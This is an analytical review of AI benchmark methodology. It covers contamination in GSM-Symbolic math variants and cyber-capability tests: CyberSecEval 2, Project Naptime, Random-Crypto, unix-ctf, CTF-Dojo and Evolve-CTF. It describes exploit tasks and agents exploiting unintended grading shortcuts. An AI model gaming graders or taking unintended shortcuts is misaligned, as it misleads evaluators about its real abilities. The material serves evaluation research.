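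One variant has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all. When Długosz and colleagues gave it to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, the model made an arithmetic mistake, adding the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148. It then made a reasoning mistake by subtracting the total from that sum, got a negative number, and responded that the question was faulty.

The shift affects the whole benchmark. Długosz and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the whole numbers in the originals with those in the variants. The value was 0.12 (p < 0.001), which means that at some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it differs by 12 percentage points between the two sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed that the variants had more three-digit answers but considered the change too small to matter. They had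 needed wider ranges because many combinations of numbers failed the templates' conditions.

Their own data suggest it mattered a little. They checked the calculations Gemma2-9b-it wrote out and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a question needs three calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by nearly 2 points.

Długosz and colleagues added number size to their mixed model, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. This sum is about 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.4 for the variant above. For phi-2, each extra unit of the sum cut the odds of success by 24%. The table gives the effect of being a variant before and after this adjustment, for the eight models with a significant drop.

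| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjusting for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 (p < 0.001) | 0.31 (p < 0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 (p = 0.013) | 0.59 (p = 0.239) |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 (p = 0.030) | 0.49 (p = 0.081) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 (p = 0.043) | 0.58 (p = 0.133) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 (p = 0.025) | 0.66 (p = 0.207) |
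| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 (p = 0.024) | 0.40 (p = 0.013) |
| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 (p = 0.042) | 0.49 (p = 0.046) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 (p = 0.026) | 0.45 (p = 0.013) |

The adjustment makes the drop non-significant for four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for these cases, which is too strong because Gemma-2b's odds ratio barely moves, from 0.42 to 0.49, and its p-value rises to just above 5%. Phi-3.5-mini is the only model for which the adjustment removes about half of the effect. Of the four drops that remain significant, only phi-2's survives correction for multiple tests. The measure of number size also ignores fractions, carrying and the size of intermediate results, so it may miss some of the added difficulty.

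In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) deliberately varied the size of the numbers. They wrote 250 templates from GSM8K questions. For each template, they generated 1,000 variants with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. Llama-3.1-70b-Instruct, the best of the six models they tested, solved 88.8% of the variants with small numbers and 52.1% of those with large ones. Memory of the original questions is unlikely to explain this difference, because both sets of variants were new and came from the same templates.

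Most of the additional errors were in arithmetic. Yang and colleagues used another language model to separate wrong calculations from wrong reasoning. On average, the share of solutions that failed only because of a calculation error rose from 3.3% on the original problems to 44.8% on the variants with large numbers, while the share with faulty reasoning rose from 9.9% to 19.2%. Large numbers therefore seem to disrupt reasoning as well as arithmetic, which makes it hard to separate the two completely.

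### Letting the model write a program

Długosz and colleagues also asked the eight models to answer with a short Python program, which a computer then ran. The models still had to work out the steps but no longer had to do the arithmetic. Number size then had no significant effect on any of the eight, though it had been what psychometricians call a radical for some of them when they worked unaided.

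Phi-2's gap also disappeared. With the simpler of two program formats, it solved 63% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, increases of 3 and 27 points. This is some of the best evidence on the cause of its gap. Asking for a program also makes it harder to use a remembered answer, but if memory had been the main cause, phi-2's score on the originals should have fallen towards its score on the variants. The only gap that survived correction for multiple tests therefore seems to be mostly due to arithmetic.

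Długosz and colleagues attribute the gaps for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral to patterns learned from training data, mainly because they found no other explanation. Both gaps stopped being significant when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt. This would happen if the models relied heavily on familiar wording, but also if the original gaps were partly due to chance.

### Adding irrelevant details

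The most dramatic result in the original paper came from a different kind of variant, which adds an irrelevant detail to the question. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on ordinary variants and 63.1% on those with an irrelevant detail. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for every model.

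A replication in March 2026 tested whether this was still true of newer models. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the distractor questions, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distractors for 945 variants. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found drops in score similar to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each distractor was irrelevant. On the 117 questions whose distractors passed, scores fell by only 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

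The replicators concluded that the models had mostly been reacting to ambiguous questions. This is plausible, since a person might also wonder why a question mentions small kiwis. But the filter may have removed questions that were merely tricky. For example, it rejected a distractor about last month's sale price, which a careful reader could probably ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the distractors and GPT-5.5 accepted 12%, but the drops in accuracy were not significant with either judge. With only 117 questions, a true drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

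The replication compares variants with and without distractors, so it does not test whether newer models do better on the originals than on ordinary variants. Such a gap would now be hard to detect, because a strong model can solve nearly all these questions without having seen them. It would score about the same on originals and variants even if it had memorised every original.

### What a gap can show

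A gap between a model's scores on the original problems and on their variants can come from memorisation, a hidden change in difficulty, chance, or a combination of these. The gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

Generating more variants does little to rule out chance as the reason a model scores higher on the originals, because the number of originals stays the same. Mathstral's scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across sets of 100 questions. If the standard deviation scales with the inverse square root of the number of tasks, it would be about 5.5 points on a benchmark of 40 tasks, the size of Cybench. A model could then score 11 points (two standard deviations) higher on the originals by chance, even with thousands of variants of each task.

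Hidden changes in difficulty probably tend to make variants harder, because people who write questions often choose convenient values, while a generator draws from whatever range its designer allows. But variants can also be easier than the originals, and this can hide contamination by offsetting the drop in score that a model would otherwise show if it had memorised the originals.

Models that could not have seen the original questions would help to separate difficulty from memorisation. If they also did worse on the variants, the variants would probably be harder. The study of programming problems released before and after training cutoffs had such a control, but GSM-Symbolic has none because all 25 models tested came out after GSM8K was published. Rewritten versions of old hacking challenges have the same problem, because solutions to the originals were often public before the tested models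 were trained.

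## CyberSecEval 2: randomly generated programs and the effect of tools

When hacking challenges are generated from scratch, a model has no published original to remember. In April 2024, Meta took this approach in one part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Models had to exploit programs of about 100 lines, most of them randomly generated.

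The models tested in CyberSecEval 2 are long out of date, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But two months after the paper came out, a team at Google gave models better tools for the same benchmark and got very different results, which shows how much the difficulty of a challenge can depend on the solver's tools.

### A program built around its own solution

A random program with a random weakness might be impossible to exploit, so the generator produces each program together with an input that solves it. In the simplest tests, it starts with a random string of characters and lists some of the string's properties, such as its length and number of capital letters. It then writes a program that checks for those properties, which guarantees that at least the original string will pass. The model is given the program but not the string, and has to compose a string that passes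 every check.

With this guarantee, designers don't need to spend hours proving that players can exploit the bugs, as AutoCTF's developers did. Running every known answer through the grader would also catch faults like the one in picoCTF's Internet Inspection challenge, where the grader rejected some correct answers. RangeBench, a later tool that generates whole networks, runs an attack to check that its challenges are solvable.

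A known winning input proves that a solution exists, but it does not show how hard that solution is to find or whether there is a much easier, unintended one.

### Four types of test

| Test type | Language | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| String constraints | JavaScript, C, Python | Compose an input that passes every check | Share of checks passed |
| SQL injection | Python with a database | Slip a command into the input that changes a database entry | 1 or 0 |
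| Basic buffer overflow | C | Send more data than a block of memory can hold, so that a nearby number takes a required value | 0.5 for changing the number, 1 for the required value |
| Diverse memory exploits | C, C++ | Trigger one of several kinds of memory bug | 1 or 0 |

The diverse memory tests mix generated programs with handwritten ones, which can leak like any other public challenge.

Partial credit inflates some scores. In one published example of a string test, the program checks 20 properties, many of which most passwords have, such as containing a vowel and not being a palindrome. The string "Password1" passes 14 of the checks and would score 0.70, even though someone could guess it without reading the program.

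In the buffer overflow tests, the generator varies the memory layout and the required number. Like changing the key in the shift cipher, this prevents a model from reusing a memorised answer but not from applying a learned pattern. The SQL injection tests also use random names for variables and tables. Bhatt and colleagues randomised these names to make the challenge harder, so they treated them as a radical, although the names might look like incidentals.

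### Scores in 2024

Bhatt and colleagues gave every model the same generated set of challenges and averaged each model's scores over several attempts. Scores from different laboratories are harder to compare, because the first step in the instructions in Meta's *Vulnerability Exploitation* is to generate a new set of challenges.

Models that were good at general coding, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, did best, but none did well. Most models scored zero on every SQL injection test, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%. Most also scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05. The best score on the diverse memory tests was 0.24.

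Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2*, which announced a public leaderboard for the benchmark, repeated this conclusion.

### Project Naptime

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Two of its members, Glazunov and Brand (2024), argued that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise a nearly correct answer, whereas human experts form a guess, test it and try again.

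Glazunov and Brand's system, Project Naptime, lets a model browse the code, run Python scripts, and use a debugger to see how the program handles different inputs. When the model reports success, the system checks the result automatically. Each attempt lasts up to 16 steps, and the model can make several independent attempts at a task.

With the tools, GPT-4 Turbo raised the top score on buffer overflow from 0.05 to 1.00. It also raised the top score on the diverse memory tests, which Glazunov and Brand call "advanced memory corruption", from 0.24 to 0.76. Memorization is unlikely to explain these scores, because the programs were synthetic and the same model did far worse without the tools.

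These headline figures still exaggerate the effect of tools. Meta's scores are averages of single replies, whereas the Naptime scores are based on the best of up to 20 attempts. The 0.24 was also another model's score on memory corruption, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16.

On buffer overflow, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.02, in Glazunov and Brand's repeat of Meta's test, to 0.71. On memory corruption, most of the single-attempt gain came from a change in scoring. A program can keep running after an input has damaged its memory, in which case a model gets no credit for finding the bug. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a checker that detects such damage more consistently. This alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, and Naptime raised it only to 0.36. The tools made more difference over 20 attempts, raising the score from 0.42 to 0.76.

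### Faults in the generated tests

Some of the memory corruption programs had a much easier solution than the intended one. They contained a routine that halted the program when the input contained an unexpected character, and the scoring counted this as a successful crash. The guarantee that each program was solvable could not rule out this fault, because the intended solution still worked.

GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro disappeared when Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut. Over 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58.

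The buffer overflow prompt had a different problem. It didn't mention that the model needed to exploit a memory bug. Glazunov and Brand left the prompt unchanged for their main results, then tried adding one sentence to explain this. With Naptime and 20 attempts, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72, so much of the apparent lack of hacking ability was a failure to guess what the task was.

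A model could also earn half marks on the buffer overflow tests by luck, if the length of its input fell within a four-byte range. Without tools, every success in the repeated attempts was earned this way. The GPT models varied their replies more than the Gemini models did, so they hit the range more often. Over 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02. With Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99.

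The step limit also lowered some agents' scores. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the limit to 32 steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts at the original memory corruption tests rose from 0.60 to 0.76. Token budgets caused similar failures in the later Evolve-CTF experiments.

### How tools change which challenges are hard

With the shortcut removed and AddressSanitizer in place, the scores for a single attempt were as follows.

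| Model | Buffer overflow, no tools | Buffer overflow, Naptime | Memory corruption, no tools | Memory corruption, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Without tools, all four models did worse on the buffer overflow tests than on the memory corruption tests. With Naptime, this order reversed for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro but not for the two smaller models. The difficulty of a test therefore depended on the combination of challenge, model and scaffold.

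A likely reason is that buffer overflow tests require the model to count bytes exactly and convert a number into the form the computer stores in memory. A Python script does both reliably, but the model still has to use the tools correctly. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to request the code, write a valid script, run the program and report the result within one attempt. They changed several things at once, so their results cannot show how much each tool contributed.

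This dependence can badly mislead a tester who calibrates challenges with one scaffold and uses them with another. Suppose a tester calibrates the buffer overflow and memory corruption tests on GPT-4 Turbo without tools, using the Rasch model and setting GPT-4 Turbo's ability at zero. If the scores in the table are treated as chances of success, buffer overflow has a difficulty of 3.9 and memory corruption a difficulty of 1.0. The tester then gives GPT-4 Turbo Naptime and runs only the buffer overflow tests. Its score of 0.71 implies an ability of 4.8, which predicts a 98% chance of success on memory corruption, but its actual score there was 0.32. Half marks make this calculation rough, but they cannot explain so large a gap.

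Ge and colleagues model a coding agent's ability as the language model's ability plus a contribution from the scaffold, which they assume is the same on every task. Their model would fail here too, because Naptime adds 4.8 units to GPT-4 Turbo's ability on buffer overflow but only 0.3 on memory corruption. The two findings are compatible, since Ge and colleagues compared agents that could all use tools, whereas Glazunov and Brand compared having tools with having none. Difficulties may still carry over fairly well between similar scaffolds.

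*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) therefore describes the difficulty in such models as "apparent". The difficulty estimate can also reflect how strict the grading is or how familiar the task is, and the estimate of an agent's ability can reflect the quality of its tools. For example, CWE-bench's count of tasks above its strongest agent's ability applies only to that agent with the scaffold it used. A better scaffold could change how many tasks are above the agent's ability, and which ones.

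A scaffold can also do so much of the work that the model has little effect on the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined a test in which agents had to collect data from an unreliable online service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, while the model only filled in a few details. Claude and another model, Kimi, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. The scores therefore showed almost nothing about the models' ability, even if the tasks would have been hard without the scaffold.

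Better scaffolds have also raised scores on human-written challenges. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* cites InterCode-CTF, where the reported success rate rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the agent. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, which reported the 92%, found that a simple agent design was enough. Some of the rise could come from models remembering public solutions, so Naptime's results on generated programs are clearer evidence of a scaffold's effect.

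Extra attempts can also raise an agent's score in a way that could be mistaken for an improvement in its scaffold. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold during a test. The researchers ran the original agent 16 times on each target to check whether the new scaffold achieves more than repeated tries with the old one. Glazunov and Brand similarly gave models 20 attempts both with and without Naptime.

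According to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), researchers rarely measure directly how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. The paper's test system, Corral, varies the two independently on a fixed set of tasks. Using the same design with a cyber generator would show whether the order of difficulty stays the same when the scaffold changes. But testing 11 models with three scaffolds instead of one would triple the number of runs needed for calibration.

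### Later use

Meta used the tests again in July 2024, a month after Naptime, to assess its Llama 3 models. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report that the largest model, Llama 3 405B, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). They call this incremental progress that does not overcome language models' general weakness at exploitation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds that Llama 3 did no better on these challenges than traditional tools that don't use a language model.

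The models again had no tools. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Naptime had shown how much tools could help, and say they plan to explore tool use in future work. They also list the "toy" size of the programs as a limitation. The lack of tools is a serious weakness in a test meant to inform the release of Llama 3, because anyone can download the model and connect it to a debugger. The scores measure only the model's unaided replies, so they don't establish what an attacker could do with it.

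The tests are still available in Inspect Evals, a library that UK AISI maintains. Its version, *CyberSecEval_2*, runs 100 exploitation cases four times each by default and received updates in early 2026. Nobody appears to have published scores for current models.

Today's strongest models would probably get similar scores on these tests if they had tools. GPT-4 Turbo got full marks on buffer overflow within ten attempts in 2024. The corrected memory corruption tests left more room for improvement, but Claude Mythos Preview has since found unknown flaws in real software, which is much harder than exploiting a 100-line program. Scores without tools might still differ between models, but they would be hard to compare with those from 2024 because many current models reason at length before they reply, even when the prompt permits only a bare answer.

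## Random-Crypto: what happens when a model trains on the generator

The models tested in CyberSecEval 2 had probably never been trained on challenges from its generator, but anyone who has a generator can use it to make training material. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained a small language model on challenges from their own generator, Random-Crypto, then tested it on new challenges from the same generator.

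### Fifty types of challenge

Random-Crypto has 50 types of cryptographic challenge in eight groups, although the paper lists only 48. The largest group contains classical ciphers and simple encodings such as Caesar shifts and Morse code. Other groups cover modern encryption methods, weak random number generators and flawed digital signatures. Each type is a template. The program picks a type, chooses random values such as the key, and encrypts a random flag. A language model then writes a story of at most 30 words around the encrypted text.

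A careless story could make an instance harder, because the story has to supply any information the solver needs. It could also make an instance easier, because the story writer's instructions include the name of the cipher and sometimes its weakness, but don't include a requirement to keep either secret.

Muzsai and colleagues used their own judgement to label each challenge type easy, medium or hard, with at least 16 types at each level. Easy meant that a person could solve the challenge by hand within minutes, and hard meant that it needed advanced knowledge of cryptography. They did not check these labels against how often people solved the challenges.

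They solved at least one instance of every type and reviewed the ranges of random values to rule out trivial or impossible cases. The Caesar template, for example, picks a shift from 1 to 25, which avoids the shift of zero that picoCTF's generator allowed. Solving one instance will expose a template that never works but will usually miss a rare fault like the one in picoCTF's grader.

The generator produced 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, all checked by hand, for testing only. There are 50 challenge types, so the test set probably has one instance of each, in which case the scores can't show how much difficulty varies within a type.

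### What training did to the scores

Before any training, tools made a large difference, as they had in Project Naptime. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.32 on pass@8 without tools and 0.92 when it could run Python code, even though content filters blocked some of its attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, rose only from 0.02 to 0.10.

Muzsai and colleagues then trained the Llama model by reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each practice challenge, and the algorithm reinforced the behaviour in the attempts that earned more reward. The right flag earned the largest reward, while working code and correct formatting earned smaller ones. They trained one version without hints, one with hints throughout, and one with hints for roughly the first half of training. They tested all three on Random-Crypto, 120 picoCTF challenges and a multiple-choice cryptography quiz.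 The table gives pass@8 unless otherwise stated, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Training | Random-Crypto | Random-Crypto, solved in at least 5 of 8 attempts | picoCTF | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.08 (+0.01) | 0.03 (−0.01) |
| Hints | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.04 (0.00) |
| Hints, then none | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.19 (+0.15) |

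A model can reach a pass@8 of 0.88 by succeeding on just 23% of its attempts at every challenge, so that score doesn't show near-mastery. The version trained without hints succeeded on most of its attempts for only about a quarter of the challenges.

Some of the improvement came from learning to work with the scaffold. The untrained model often wrote a suitable program but then made up an answer without waiting for the output, which ended the attempt. Over some 250 training steps, the share of programs that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% in the first 50 steps. The share of attempts that found the flag grew more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run.

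### Two baselines

The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores. According to the text, pass@8 rose from 0.35 to 0.88. The improvements in the results table imply a starting score of 0.10, which matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test challenges. A score of 0.35 can't come from 50 challenges, since each one is worth 0.02 and 0.35 isn't a multiple of 0.02.

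This matters because the model trained only on easy challenges. If 0.88 refers to all 50 test challenges, the model solved 44 of them. At most 18 of those could be easy, so at least 26 were of types it had never practised, which would be impressive evidence of a general skill. If 0.88 refers only to the easy test challenges, the model had practised every type in the test.

The second possibility seems more likely. The text describes these results as from the easy subset, and scores of 0.35 and 0.88 would fit 6 and then 15 solves out of 17 challenges. A model that solved easy practice challenges in only 30% of its attempts would also be unlikely to solve most of the hard ones. But no set of 16 to 18 challenges can produce the 0.90 reported for the other two versions, so neither explanation accounts for every number.

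### Transfer to other tests

On picoCTF, the version trained without hints gained 0.01, or about one challenge out of 120. Even this gain is doubtful, because the text gives the untrained model's score as 0.10. If that figure is correct, training without hints made the model slightly worse.

Of the 120 challenges in the picoCTF test, 95 came with files, such as images and compiled programs, that the agent could not handle efficiently. An agent that solved none of those could score at most 0.21. The two versions trained with hints scored 0.18, close to that limit, so the files don't explain why the version trained without hints stayed at 0.08.

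The quiz scores are very weak evidence of how much the models know about cryptography. Each of the 135 questions had between four and eight options, so eight blind guesses per question would be expected to include a correct answer on at least 66% of them. The trained models scored between 3% and 19%. Muzsai and colleagues kept the prompt from the hacking challenges, with its request for a flag, and most versions of the model tended to give a wrong answer after their reasoning. The gain of 0.15 may be largely due to one version handling an unfamiliar answer format better.

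Muzsai and colleagues conclude that training on Random-Crypto gives models transferable problem-solving abilities, but their results support only the weaker claim that it sometimes does. All three versions did about equally well on new Random-Crypto instances, yet two of them gained eleven times as much on picoCTF as the third. The Random-Crypto scores alone could not have shown this difference. The paper reports a single training run for each version, so another run might have produced a different pattern.

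### Learning a template

Generated challenges prevent a model from reciting old answers, but the model can still learn the template behind them. *REASONING GYM* (2025) argues that its library of more than 100 task generators for training models eliminates concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical, but this rules out only the memorisation of instances.

Random-Crypto trained its model on about 1,000 challenges from at most 18 easy types, which is more than 50 of each if the program picked them evenly. After 50 Caesar ciphers, a model can learn to write a loop that tries every shift and looks for readable text. If the story names the cipher, the model doesn't have to work out which routine to use.

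One could describe this as narrow overfitting, meaning that the model has learned a fixed set of routines and its score would collapse on challenges that need a different one. The flat picoCTF result for the version trained without hints fits this description.

But a model that can solve any Caesar cipher has also gained a real skill. Students learn cryptography in much the same way, and the Brazilian students who practised on generated problems improved too. It would be odd to call this cheating, because much of practical hacking consists of recognising a known type of weakness in a new target, and someone who has practised 50 types is better at finding those 50.

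The two descriptions are compatible, and which one applies depends on what a tester wants to conclude. Practice on the generator improves a model's ability to solve common textbook ciphers, so the higher score is valid as a measure of that ability. The same practice counts as contamination if the tester wants to show that the model is good at hacking in general, because it raises the score much more than the general ability. The available results are consistent with the model having become better at the challenge types it practised and at using its tools, but how much broader skill it gained is uncertain.

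### Keeping whole templates out of training

Researchers can separate these effects by keeping some templates out of training entirely, then testing the model on new instances of both the practised and the held-out templates. If scores rise only on the practised templates, the model has learned those templates. If scores rise on both, it has learned something that carries over, which could be better tool use as well as better hacking.

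*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) used this design with simulated household tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on four types of task, a model solved 68 to 96% of new instances of those types, but only 58% and 36% of two types it had not trained on. Those two types may have been harder. A training method meant to encourage exploration raised these two scores to 81% and 50%, so the choice of training method affects how well a model's skill transfers to new types of task.

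Training on more kinds of task does not guarantee transfer either. *MindTopo* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, trained five versions of a model, each on four of five environments, and found that transfer to other tasks was uneven.

Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in hacking, in *unix-ctf*. Their generator hides flags in a Linux system using 155 techniques, such as putting a flag in a file's metadata or an email header. They trained Qwen3-8B, another small model, with reinforcement learning on all but 15 of the techniques, then gave it 15 new instances of each held-out technique.

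| Version of the model | Held-out techniques (225 instances) | InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.6% | 32% |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | 43.6% | 23% |

Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled the solve rate on techniques the model had not practised, so the model had learned more than separate routines. In the warm-up, the model imitated 492 successful runs by a different model. The warm-up's result is harder to interpret because Bradway and colleagues do not say whether those runs excluded the 15 held-out techniques.

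A held-out test is also weaker evidence when its templates resemble those available for training. One held-out technique used the zstd compression format, while the library available for training included three other compression formats. Another used a type of scheduled job, and the library included several other types. A model could solve these by slightly adapting a routine it had practised. Bradway and colleagues also report no matching test on practised techniques, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement carried over.

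InterCode-CTF differs more from the training data because people wrote its challenges. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 23 to 32 tasks. The model solved 17 tasks it had previously failed but failed 8 it had previously solved. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The version with the warm-up did best on the held-out techniques but gained nothing on InterCode-CTF. Held-out templates from the same generator still share features with the training templates, such as the flag format and the way the generator sets up each system, and a model can learn those too.

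Each version had only one training run, and the 225 instances come from just 15 techniques. Bradway and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if all 225 were independent, which understates the uncertainty.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model at several distances from its training tasks. The researchers trained the model on 13 categories of task from Reasoning Gym, then tested it on harder instances from those categories, on problem types missing from training, and on outside benchmarks. Scores at each level would show roughly how far a model's skill extends beyond the tasks it trained on.

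An average over templates can hide the same information. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained models on visual puzzles from 191 generators and tested them on new puzzles from the same generators. The best type of model scored above 80% on only about 50 generators. A model can therefore fail to learn many of the templates it was trained on, and only separate scores for each template would show which ones.

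### How common this training has become

In 2025, training on hacking challenges was still unusual. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 earlier cyber test environments, none of which included training tasks. The list leaves out Random-Crypto, which had appeared two months before the paper.

CTF-Dojo contains 658 challenges that people wrote for 50 competitions. A language model writes the set-up files for each challenge, a task that can take an expert up to an hour. Zhuo and colleagues had two models attempt the challenges, collected 486 successful runs, and trained smaller models to imitate them. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, improved from an average score of 20.3% to 31.9% across InterCode-CTF, the NYU challenges and Cybench. They had removed three challenges that also appeared in those benchmarks,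 so the gain is evidence of transfer to different challenges. The variety of the training material may have helped, but the models and training methods differ too much from those of Random-Crypto to be sure.

Zhuo and colleagues also varied incidental details between attempts, including file locations, network port numbers and flags. With four attempts per challenge, one model solved 211 challenges in the varied environments and 169 in fixed ones. They measured this while collecting the runs, before any training on them, yet they take it as proof that variety prevents overfitting. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that changing the set-up sometimes fixes a faulty environment.

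Training can also teach a model to take shortcuts. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo accepts any run that produces the right flag, without checking how the agent got it. If an agent found an exposed flag, a model trained on that run would learn to look for exposed flags. Generators make this worse, because a shortcut in a template appears in every instance. A model trained on CyberSecEval 2's memory tests, for instance, would have had many chances to discover their unintended shortcut.

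*Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models without real environments. It used language models to simulate hacking sessions and trained other models on the transcripts, which raised scores on the same three benchmarks by up to 11.4 percentage points. It used 9,464 simulated sessions, about 19 times as many runs as CTF-Dojo.

Leading AI companies now also train models on security work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) says the model is the company's first trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. It solved 77.6% of OpenAI's CTF challenges, compared with 67.4% for its predecessor, though the two models also differed in other ways. A blog post, *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), suggests that reinforcement learning on cyberattacks explains most of Claude Mythos's progress in hacking. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a computer can easily check whether an attack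 worked.

If companies train models on large collections of hacking tasks, a tester can't assume that an unpublished template is new to a model, because the company may have written a similar one. Publishing a generator, as Muzsai and colleagues did, makes this problem worse because developers can use the code to produce unlimited practice material. Bradway and colleagues kept their scripts private to avoid helping attackers, which also makes it harder for other developers to train on them, but they published the names of all 155 techniques and working examples of six.

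Language models may make leaked templates easier to replace. In unix-ctf, one model generated ways to hide a flag and another turned them into reusable scripts. Automatic checks then tested whether the flag was absent from plain text and whether a matching script could recover it. Of 750 attempts, 656 passed, but many were near-duplicates, leaving 155 distinct techniques. Bradway and colleagues acknowledge that their library can contain only techniques that the model writing it had already learned. Other models with similar training data have probably learned most of them too.

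## Evolve-CTF: one challenge rewritten 23 ways

Testers can seldom be sure that a generated template is new to a model, so some start from a challenge the model has probably seen and change how it looks. In February 2026, Honarvar and colleagues at Imperial College London, working with UK AISI, published a tool for this called Evolve-CTF. It rewrites the code of a Python challenge in 23 ways without changing what the program does. The weakness and the method of exploiting it also stay the same. If a model reliably solves the original but not a rewritten version, the rewriting must have caused the failure.

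### Changing the text but not the behaviour

Evolve-CTF changes a program's source code only in ways that don't affect its output. One change replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with random programming terms or strings in several languages. Others insert loops that never run, redundant conditions, unneeded functions or misleading comments. The inserted code sometimes reuses variable names from the original, which makes it harder to recognise as padding.

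A combined rewrite uses all four insertions but less of each, to keep the file about as long as it would be with only one. A separate program, PyObfuscator, can also rename everything, encrypt the text strings and compress the code, which makes it unreadable until someone unpacks it.

The tool uses each challenge's reference solution to confirm that every rewritten version is still solvable. As in CyberSecEval 2, this check does not show how hard each version is.

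The versions cover every combination of three choices: whether to apply renaming, which of the five insertion rewrites to use, if any, and whether to run the code through PyObfuscator. That makes 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions, counting the original. Every version therefore has a partner that differs from it only in renaming, and another that differs only in obfuscation. A tester can compare the effect of renaming on plain code with its effect on code full of inserted loops.

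The study used only one copy of each version. Evolve-CTF places its insertions at random, so one version could be unusually hard by chance, and these chance differences average out only across challenges.

### Solve rates and tool use

Honarvar and colleagues rewrote 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They tested nine models, four of them also with a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on every version of each challenge, for 24,960 runs in all. A run ended when the agent submitted three wrong flags or used 200,000 tokens.

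| Version | Solved | Estimate without three trivial challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 98% |
| Renaming | 97.3% | 97% |
| Inserted comments | 97.0% | 96% |
| Inserted loops | 88.5% | 86% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 56% |
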